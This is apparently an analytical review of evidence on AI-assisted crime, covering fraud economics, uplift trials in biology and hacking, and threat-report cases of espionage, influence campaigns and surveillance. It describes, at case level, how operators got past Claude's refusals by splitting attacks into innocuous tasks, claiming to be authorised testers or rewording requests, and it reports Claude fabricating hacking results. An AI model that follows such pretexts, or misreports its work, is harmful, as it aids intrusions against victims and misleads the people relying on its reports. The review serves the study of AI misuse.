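Burns Koven concludes that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. That may be true, but large gangs can also afford more tools, so the payments could be a sign of size and not its cause. Other figures in the same testimony make this explanation more likely. Scams whose operators bought ready-made phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those whose operators bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. The accounts alone are unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 238, and it is probably the serious operations that buy such things.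 The group without visible payments must also include some scammers who used a free chatbot or paid for AI by card.

Even so, INTERPOL (2026) seems to have repeated the 4.5-fold difference in average takings, stating that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". If INTERPOL took the ratio from Chainalysis, it changed the meaning, because Chainalysis measured how much scams took in, not how much profit they made.

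A much larger American estimate also appears to be derived from the FBI's figure. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025. The federation adjusted the FBI's data for unreported crimes, which made the total about 7.1 times larger. The FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1 is $6.3 billion. The federation therefore seems to have assumed that victims of AI-assisted fraud report the crime as often as other victims do, and its estimate adds no new evidence about AI.

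Outside the United States, the main totals don't separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. INTERPOL cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that organised fraud and scams cost $442 billion worldwide. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. In the introduction, Europol argues that AI makes fraud easier to get into and lets fraudsters personalise their approaches, but it gives no monetary figure there for either effect.

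These figures also all measure losses or takings, not profit. A gang's profit depends on what it spends on advertisements, staff, accounts and money laundering, and the cases from OpenAI and Anthropic contain almost no information about these costs.

### Why a cheaper attempt matters

Cost is central to the argument that AI will increase crime. A criminal who cares only about money will target someone if the chance of success multiplied by the likely takings is greater than the cost of the attempt. When that cost falls, more people become worth targeting, even if an AI model is no more persuasive than the worker it replaced.

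Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a gang spends $1 on advertising to reach each person and $19 on a worker's time for the conversation, and one person in a hundred pays. If a model can hold the conversation for $1 with the same success rate, the total cost of an attempt falls from $20 to $2.

| Illustrative target | Average takings per attempt | Profit with a worker | Profit with a model |
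|---|---|---|---|
| Would lose $5,000 | $50 | $30 | $48 |
| Would lose $500 | $5 | −$15 | $3 |

With paid workers, the gang makes money only from the richer targets. If it can reach 1,000 of them, it gets 10 victims and a profit of $30,000. With the model, it can also approach 50,000 of the poorer ones, which brings it to 510 victims and a profit of $198,000. Most of the growth comes from people it would previously have ignored.

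The result depends on the costs that AI doesn't reduce. If advertising cost $6 per person instead of $1, an attempt with the model would cost $7, and the gang would lose $2 on each of the poorer targets. OpenAI's emphasis on distribution suggests that such costs are a real limit. Forced labour also weakens the argument, because a gang that barely pays its workers saves less by replacing them. Such a gang may gain more from translation than from automation, since translation lets it target people in countries whose languages its workers don't speak.

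If the argument is right, AI-assisted fraud should produce more victims with smaller average losses. The FBI's data don't show this clearly. AI-related investment complaints had an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. In romance fraud, the average was lower for AI-related complaints, at about $30,400 compared with $40,100 for all complaints. The data are a poor test, because people who lose small sums have less reason to report them, and victims who never suspected a bot won't mention one. The dating apps fit the prediction better, with many thousands of users buying coins to talk to personas that cost the studio very little to run.

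The same reasoning applies to data theft. Most of the 1.8 million apps frkoo searched presumably contained nothing useful, but searching one more took almost no effort. Ordinary software could have done this searching before language models existed. AI makes more difference after the break-in, when the attacker has to make sense of an unfamiliar system. Anthropic argues that companies with unusual or little-known systems used to have some protection because intruders needed time to learn those systems, and that they no longer have it.

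## How much does AI add to what one person can do?

To measure uplift in a case such as Frkoo's, an investigator would have to do a subtraction:

*Uplift = the result with AI − the result the same person would have got without AI*

A case report can describe what someone did with AI, but not what they would have done without it. Researchers can estimate that with a randomised controlled trial, in which they give everyone the same task and randomly choose who may use AI. They use the results of the group without AI to estimate how the other group would have done without it. The measured effect of AI is an average for the people, tasks and models in the trial, so it doesn't show how much AI helped any one participant.

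The choice of comparison group matters a lot. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one inexperienced person with an AI hacking agent tried to match the scores of 29 people who had entered a hacking competition the year before. The study lasted almost a year. Comparing that person with the 29 competitors can't show whether a good score came from the agent, talent or practice.

### Speed, scale and depth

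Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. It gives no units for these, but its cases show roughly what it means by them. Speed is how quickly an attacker gets from the first stolen password to the data. Scale is how many victims one operator can handle at once. Depth seems to be how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems. The three can change separately. For example, a fraudster who sends ten times as many messages has gained scale but no depth.

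All of these describe what happened with AI. To estimate what would have happened without it, Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgement of how many people such a campaign used to take. The investigators have seen a lot of attacks and may well be right, but their estimate doesn't show what this person would have achieved alone.

A person without Claude can also buy help from criminals. Hughes and colleagues describe how, since the 2000s, criminals have increasingly sold each other finished services instead of tools that are hard to use. Someone with money and almost no technical skill could already rent a network of hijacked computers or buy access to a company that another criminal had broken into. The uplift from AI looks large compared with what a beginner could do with nothing, but much smaller if that beginner has a few hundred dollars and a forum account.

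### Knowledge and labour

AI can supply knowledge that a person lacks. A novice can learn from a chatbot how to exploit a flaw, for example, which increases the number of people who are able to attack. AI can also do work that a person could have done alone. An expert who leaves an agent to check 10,000 servers overnight saves labour and can reach more victims.

Agents complicate this distinction, because the user can get a result without learning anything. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that computers have separated skill from ability. His example is the "script kiddie", a hacker who runs other people's tools without understanding how they work. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap greatly, although he also thinks that models do better when skilled people use them.

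Schneier worries about who these new attackers will be. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but they rarely do so, and he thinks this is partly because their long training also teaches professional ethics. People who get the ability without the training don't learn those ethics. He offers no data for this, and the long training may also put off people who want quick results.

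### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with hands-on laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

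Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. On the cell culture task, where more people succeeded, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group passed, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step.

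Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, the result makes a very large effect from these models unlikely.

The participants' behaviour suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it's easier to copy a technique from a video than from written instructions. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners would have struggled to notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

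Beginners' relative gains are much larger when the test is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models of the same generation were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet. This figure compares odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That gain of some 12 percentage points is slightly smaller than the 13.5 points in Hong's cell culture task, where AI made success only 1.25 times as likely because many more people succeeded without it.

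The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This fits the other results, since writing a plan is closer to a computer test than to laboratory work. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But five people in Hong's internet group succeeded without AI, so novices' success alone is not evidence that AI helped them.

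Any such result also goes out of date quickly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects earlier trials, including a 2024 OpenAI trial of GPT-4 in which 100 participants, half experts and half students, got at most a mild benefit. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, two models of the same generation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns against using any single study as a baseline for AI in general, because the systems change fast.

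### Hackers with chatbots, then with agents

Hacking is a better test of current AI than laboratory work because a model can do the whole task itself. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, ran with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI commissioned the study. Participants had eight hours to work through three chains of linked hacking challenges. Half could use chatbots from 2025: o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

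Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, but these speedups could also be due to chance.

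Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people enough basic skill or confidence to get started and keep going. If that is right, these models mainly stopped beginners from giving up. Refusals had the opposite effect. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

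A few months later, the same team gave the challenges to an agent, Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used plain prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

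If almost nobody can finish a task without AI and an agent finishes it every time, the uplift is close to the maximum possible. But the researchers changed the model and the way of using it at the same time, so their results can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting a model act.

The second study wasn't a trial with people either. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, which is plausible, but they didn't recruit novices to try it. In one case, a model saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target. More importantly, nobody was defending the targets by watching the network, cancelling passwords or cutting off the intruder, as a company's security team might.

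Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested agents with people at the keyboard. Their 40 participants all had experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired people with similar experience and let chance decide which of each pair could use Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same company-style network. The researchers scored each weakness by its severity and also let the agent attack the network once on its own:

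| Measure | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI beat the person without it, so skilled people clearly gained from the agent. However, the top score went to someone working without AI. Two of the people without AI also got into the internal network by a route that never worked for the AI-assisted group. Of the 13 who got in with AI, 12 used the same entrance.

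The last column shows that the agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, which makes it unclear what the people contributed. Yu and colleagues argue that people were decisive in getting deeper into the network, where the agent alone failed. They give some good examples. When the model told one participant that it had run out of options, the participant told it to search more widely, and it got in. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. But the agent had only one attempt alone. Even if it had been as likely to get in as the people using it, at 65%, it would have had a 35% chance of failing.

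The evidence on fraud comes from tests of models, not trials with people. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that AISI tested 14 models on long tasks that imitate the stages of real crimes. AISI found that the models gave little practical help, although uncensored models that anyone can download were riskier than closed models with safeguards. These tests are a poor measure of how much labour AI saves. For example, Claude wrote more than two million messages for the dating apps described in Anthropic's September report, though each message takes hardly any expertise to write.

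### The hacktivist with 42 targets

Anthropic's strongest example of AI greatly increasing what one person can do is GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude in the spring of 2026 against European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14. The stolen databases totalled between 12 and 26 gigabytes and included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' applications, some of them from children. About 140,000 records from a campaign management platform included people's political opinions.

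The hacktivist then built a search engine called fafsearch for exposing people's private details. It combined the new material with data from older breaches, including national health identifiers, and held tens of millions of rows. The hacktivist put it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people connected to the targeted political movement by name. Anthropic stresses that one person built the whole platform.

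The case is impressive for its speed, scale and depth. In a single session, the hacktivist used Claude to write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. Agents handled much of the searching, code review and checking. On one site, the hacktivist tampered with the backups so that restoring them would let the attack back in.

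The case proves that one person with AI can do all this. It is also good evidence that AI saves labour, because somebody would otherwise have had to write the search engine, clean the data and study each victim's systems. A lone programmer could have done these jobs without AI, but probably not all of them in one spring.

The case shows much less about whether AI gave the hacktivist knowledge they lacked. Before using Claude on stolen API keys, the hacktivist built a scanner in the programming language Rust to find them. Anthropic doesn't say whether a model helped to write it. The hacktivist also tested the WordPress attack in a mock-up and encrypted captured passwords with a separate key for each site. Unless Claude suggested these precautions, they point to someone who already knew how to hack. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the hacktivist or the model found the WordPress flaw.

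Some of the hacktivist's uplift may also have come from tools other than Claude. The hacktivist used a publicly available framework for running hacking agents, and had agents check findings from several AI models. Without Claude, the hacktivist might have done nearly as well with another model. That would lower Claude's share of the uplift, but not the uplift from AI as a whole.

Lone hackers broke into large organisations long before language models existed. Hughes and colleagues describe people in the 1980s and early 1990s who built their own tools and attacked company and government networks, "often with surprising degrees of success". So this hacktivist might have broken into some of the 14 organisations without AI. If they could have managed ten, AI added only four. The published evidence is consistent with that, and also with AI having added all 14.

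### Scientists who already knew the subject

The same report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic withholds the researchers' names, institutions and countries, and says it isn't claiming they meant harm. Three cases involved research on dangerous viruses and two involved venoms or toxins, mostly with a stated medical purpose.

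Anthropic's estimate of how much AI helps varies with the model. Its classifiers blocked the first virus researchers' requests for help with a grant application. They limited a second virus researcher to older, weaker models, which mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers didn't block it, partly because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

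All of these people were working scientists, so we can learn little from their cases about whether AI can turn a beginner into one. Claude mainly saved labour on the grant application, since a specialist could presumably have written it in days or weeks. If the central hypothesis was new to the scientist, Claude also supplied knowledge, but an outsider can't tell whether it was new.

The cases cover newer models than the trials. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4, which Hong's participants used, was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It interprets the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are making some effort to use Claude, not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

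### Has the skill gap closed?

Anthropic's section on hacking is headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its text makes a narrower claim, that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reported this as AI removing the skill advantage of state hackers. Anthropic's heading invites that reading, although the claim in the text is about labour and tooling, not skill.

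Later in the report, Anthropic writes that "the attacks themselves are familiar". They relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other well-known methods, and none needed a wholly new technique. The Next Web summed this up as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". If old methods still work, a state's advantage over a lone hacker was largely that it had more people to apply them, and agents can now do much of that work. It is a serious change if one person can carry out an attack that used to need a team, even if every step is old.

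But this evidence is about labour, and it doesn't show that the skill gap has closed. To show that, Anthropic would need a case of a beginner doing something that only experts could do before, and its cases include few clear beginners. The nearest candidates are two Chinese undergraduates in a group whose agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of them had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic also says that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Its study of 832 banned accounts doesn't settle the question either, because it counted what people asked for and not what worked.

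TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports on security researchers who thought that AI mainly speeds up what attackers already do, and that Anthropic had played down the human part in an earlier spying campaign. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers to cybercrime learn from other members of a community, and value the friends and status that come with it. A chatbot can teach them but can't replace that community, so easier access to knowledge may produce fewer new criminals than one might expect.

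Much of the evidence against large gains for beginners dates from 2025 or earlier, when most people used models as chatbots. The RAND team's second study is a strong reason not to assume the same holds for agents. Script kiddies used to depend on scripts written by other people. An agent can now write one on demand, which makes the most difference where no ready-made script exists.

The findings that beginners gain more from AI and that experts do better with it also conflict less than they seem to, because a beginner can improve by more than an expert and still end up far behind. Whether the beginner's gain or the expert's lead matters more depends on the target. A beginner with an agent may now be as dangerous as an expert to a system with an old, unpatched flaw, because both will get in. The expert's remaining advantage could decide the outcome against a company that notices intruders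 and responds, but neither the RAND studies nor Yu's trial tested beginners with agents against such a defender.

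## How do states and organised groups run campaigns with AI?

The hacktivist with 42 targets worked alone. The advantages that a state agency or organised group has over a lone user are mostly administrative. Somebody assigns the work, the operators keep records that colleagues can use, several lines of work run at once, and somebody is waiting for the results. Three espionage cases reported by Anthropic show how this works when AI agents do much of the hacking.

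### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its service, and spent ten days tracing and banning the accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

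The group had built software around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate agents. One agent might list the services the target had exposed to the internet, while another tested stolen passwords. Each job on its own looked like ordinary security work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences.

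People stepped in at set points to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords inside the network, and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting what it found by intelligence value, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes approving the theft.

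Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It bases this on the speed and volume of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. But it doesn't say whether the percentage is of requests, hours or completed tasks. The operator's share of the time in the two examples could be from about 1% to 14%. None of these figures measures how much the operators' decisions mattered, since a two-minute approval could start a break-in.

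Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company doesn't say how much these errors slowed the group or whether they prevented any breaches.

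Throughout the campaign, Claude kept written notes of the services it had found, the passwords it had stolen and how far each attack had got, so an operator could resume the work after a break or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams once the first break-in had served its purpose. This apparent handover is better evidence of organisation than the notes or the speed of the attack, because a lone hacker could keep equally good notes but would have no other team to hand access to.

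### What the critics said

Many security researchers were unimpressed. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses and file names, that other organisations can search for in their own systems). The Stack quotes a consultant who made the same complaint and added that Anthropic had given no hint of how it identified the attackers. It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that the people playing him wanted "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules in their own favour.

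The strongest of these complaints is about missing evidence. Anthropic named no victims and didn't explain why it attributed the campaign to China, whose Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. In September 2026, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than its original wording. It also published indicators for many of its newer cases, which partly meets the criticism but doesn't help anyone check the 2025 case.

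Other critics doubted that the attack could have worked as Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar. Later evidence weakens this objection. In prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered, ordinary offenders got past refusals by claiming to have permission, and the RAND team's agent solved every hacking challenge from plain prompts. These results make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm it.

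The critics were right that the methods were old. Anthropic itself reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and that the code the group wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. People disagree about whether this matters. Defenders who already know how to stop the tools may have little new to learn, but they could have much less time to respond. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray argues that AI-enabled attacks are here to stay whatever the details of this campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated.

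### Spying on Ukraine and its suppliers

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor, included a Russian-speaking operator who used the name JackPoterz. Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with" public reports that link the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group that Microsoft tracks. The targets fit this attribution, as they included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic counts more than 20 targeted organisations. This figure must be conservative, because the actor scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

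The actor stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. The operators then spent several days working out the system's design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

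The actor broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used the networks to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had published its own report on this method in July 2026, so this part of the case doesn't rest on Anthropic's evidence alone. The actor also took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

Agents worked at every stage. They researched targets, set up phishing websites, sent the messages and watched for people who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the actor's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied files from victims' cloud storage without anyone present. The operators chose the targets and otherwise mainly revised the agents' written instructions.

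The rebuilding matters because many security products identify malware by comparing it with known samples. Once defenders had a new sample, attackers used to have to spend time and money reworking their malware. Anthropic argues that agents have shifted the work to defenders, who must now find each new version. But it says attackers can outpace detection "at least in theory", and it doesn't report how often the rebuilt malware got past these products. The argument is also weaker for defences that look for suspicious behaviour, such as an unfamiliar device downloading a whole mailbox, because changing the malware doesn't change what the attacker does with the access.

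### The group in Changsha

GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them are the undergraduates with more than a dozen possible zero-days. Anthropic says the group targeted about 50 organisations, including schools, shops, energy companies and government agencies in several countries.

The operators ran five lines of work at once: attempting break-ins; mapping government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia; searching security products for unknown flaws; developing malware; and collecting published intelligence. These lines of work were connected. For example, agents looking for flaws produced working attacks on several families of network devices, and another workflow then tried to exploit the same kinds of device at government organisations.

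For larger jobs, a lead agent divided the work among many others. They could all use saved lists of targets, stolen passwords and standing instructions, so an operator could return to a half-finished attack without explaining it again. Thirteen further agents ran unsupervised on a schedule, collecting military doctrine, defence news and US government contract notices from public sources. Other software summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report and delivered it to a portal.

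The portal suggests that somebody was reading the results, but Anthropic doesn't say who. It calls the operation espionage and finds that the collection matched state intelligence priorities, yet it names no agency or customer. Some victims also seem odd choices for espionage. Anthropic says the operators reserved their hands-on work for victims inside China. They took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company and reached a retailer's live systems. The only break-in outside China that Anthropic describes was at a Southeast Asian government agency, where the group obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses.

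The shared tools and records prove that the group was organised, but they don't show who it was organised for. The students may have been working for the state, practising for a career, trying to make money, or doing some of each.

### How people and agents divide the work

In all three operations, people set the goals and wrote the instructions, while agents did the repetitive technical work and reported back. Supervision varied with the job. GTG-1002's operators approved each important step in a break-in, whereas the Changsha group let agents collect public documents unattended. An error in a document summary does little damage, but a clumsy attack can alert the victim and waste months of work.

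This arrangement depends on written records. An agent doesn't automatically carry over information from one session to the next, so operators have it save its findings in files and read them later. Human teams need similar records when one person takes over from another. Once the files exist, it makes little difference whether a person or an agent continues the work.

Adding agents doesn't remove the need for staff. If some of a model's findings are made up, a group that runs ten times as many agents also has to check ten times as many claims. Somebody who understands the subject must then decide which stolen documents are useful. Large organisations have an advantage because they already employ translators, analysts and people who know what their superiors want.

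### Influence campaigns and how to measure them

The same methods can produce propaganda in large quantities. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, an advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write articles and to give real journalists' stories a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. More than 250 fake accounts on X shared the articles and commented on them.

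Few real people seem to have responded, and it is unclear who paid for the work. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but it couldn't identify them and found no evidence that a government was in charge. It describes a heavy focus on Congo, though only 318 articles, fewer than 4% of the total, were about the country. There is stronger evidence of central control: on 11 September 2025, the supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other.

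Investigators use the Breakout Scale to compare campaigns like this one. Nimmo (2020) proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* because researchers can rarely observe whether propaganda has changed anyone's mind, and often don't know what the propagandists wanted. In 2016, for example, Russian operatives secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. An outsider can't say whether the operatives succeeded without knowing whether they had hoped for a crowd, a fight or just some photographs.

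The scale therefore measures how far a message travels beyond the place where its authors first put it:

| Category | What the message has done | Example of an AI-assisted operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stayed in one community on one platform | Batches of tweets about Kenyan politics |
| 2 | Spread between communities on one platform, or appeared on several platforms without spreading | LKM's news sites |
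| 3 | Spread to new communities on several platforms | Fake news videos for rural voters in Bangladesh |
| 4 | Reached the mainstream media | Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
| 5 | Won repetition by celebrities or politicians | The Russian operation "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | Led to a policy response or other concrete action, or carried a call for violence | – |

Anthropic assigned the first four ratings in the table and OpenAI assigned the fifth, but the ratings are less comparable than they look. Nimmo reserves Category 3 for messages that spread organically on several platforms. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi videos that rating, though it reported no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. The radio station is hard to compare with the other campaigns for a different reason. Investigators cited by Anthropic say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary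 organisation, created the station in 2017. Its broadcasts reached real listeners, but the propaganda didn't have to break into the mainstream media because its sponsors already controlled a station.

A high rating also doesn't prove that a campaign changed anything. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the campaign. Measuring uplift requires the same comparison, but it's even harder here because elections and wars affect opinion at the same time.

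The scale suits campaigns that try to go viral, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* objects that some operations don't need a large audience. In one of Anthropic's cases, an actor whom the company links to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. A few diplomats might have been a large enough audience. Anthropic lists the testimony among material delivered in a live session, but says in its case study that it can't confirm the testimony reached the intended audience.

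OpenAI's two cases from October 2026 contrast with LKM. Dark Clark, the Russian operation with the fake research centre in Latin America, was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. The local recruits wrote much of what the centre published.

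The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of its work concerned politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk reports that the operators did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them. Still, the higher-rated campaign had real employees and relatively little AI-written text, while LKM's thousands of machine-written articles went almost unread. These cases fit OpenAI's view that distribution matters more than the text, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

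Huo notes that investigators also learned from the internal reports about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI found evidence of a connection to Politology, an organisation that reportedly succeeded Wagner's influence operations. Anthropic linked a radio propagandist who used Claude to the same organisation. If both companies are right, Politology's people were using ChatGPT for one continent and Claude for another. However, the operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate their success in the internal reports, because their superior read them.

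The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to offer articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. Editors at about a dozen outlets accepted articles, and OpenAI found nearly 100 published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation posted more after war broke out between the two countries. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write to editors and prepare internal reports. They also generated social media comments, which drew little attention. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many of them read the articles.

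### Surveillance as office work

Chinese security offices used Claude for work requiring little technical skill. Anthropic describes a city cyber police unit that used Claude to query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, following a government template, and wrote a manual on using AI for this work. The bureau also asked for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, which suggests that it wanted these details for more than its briefings.

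Claude's safeguards worked unevenly. Claude refused when a police academy student asked for a weekly report on people the authorities regarded as threats to stability. After the student reworded the request, Claude wrote guidance naming ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another of these cases, Claude complied over many sessions.

A separate operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong. Each file followed a standard form, which covered scandals and anything else the state could use as leverage. One operator managed four lines of this work. According to Anthropic, many teams of analysts once did such work for the unit, and a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. This would be a striking case of AI replacing staff in a security agency,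 but Anthropic's account gives no figures for the earlier staff or their output.

These operations show why having a customer is strong evidence of organisation. Anyone can ask a model to summarise 30 news articles, but someone who does so every day, in an official format and with recommendations that only a ministry could carry out, is probably writing for a government. The writer may still be a contractor, as Anthropic believes with medium confidence about one Chinese operation.

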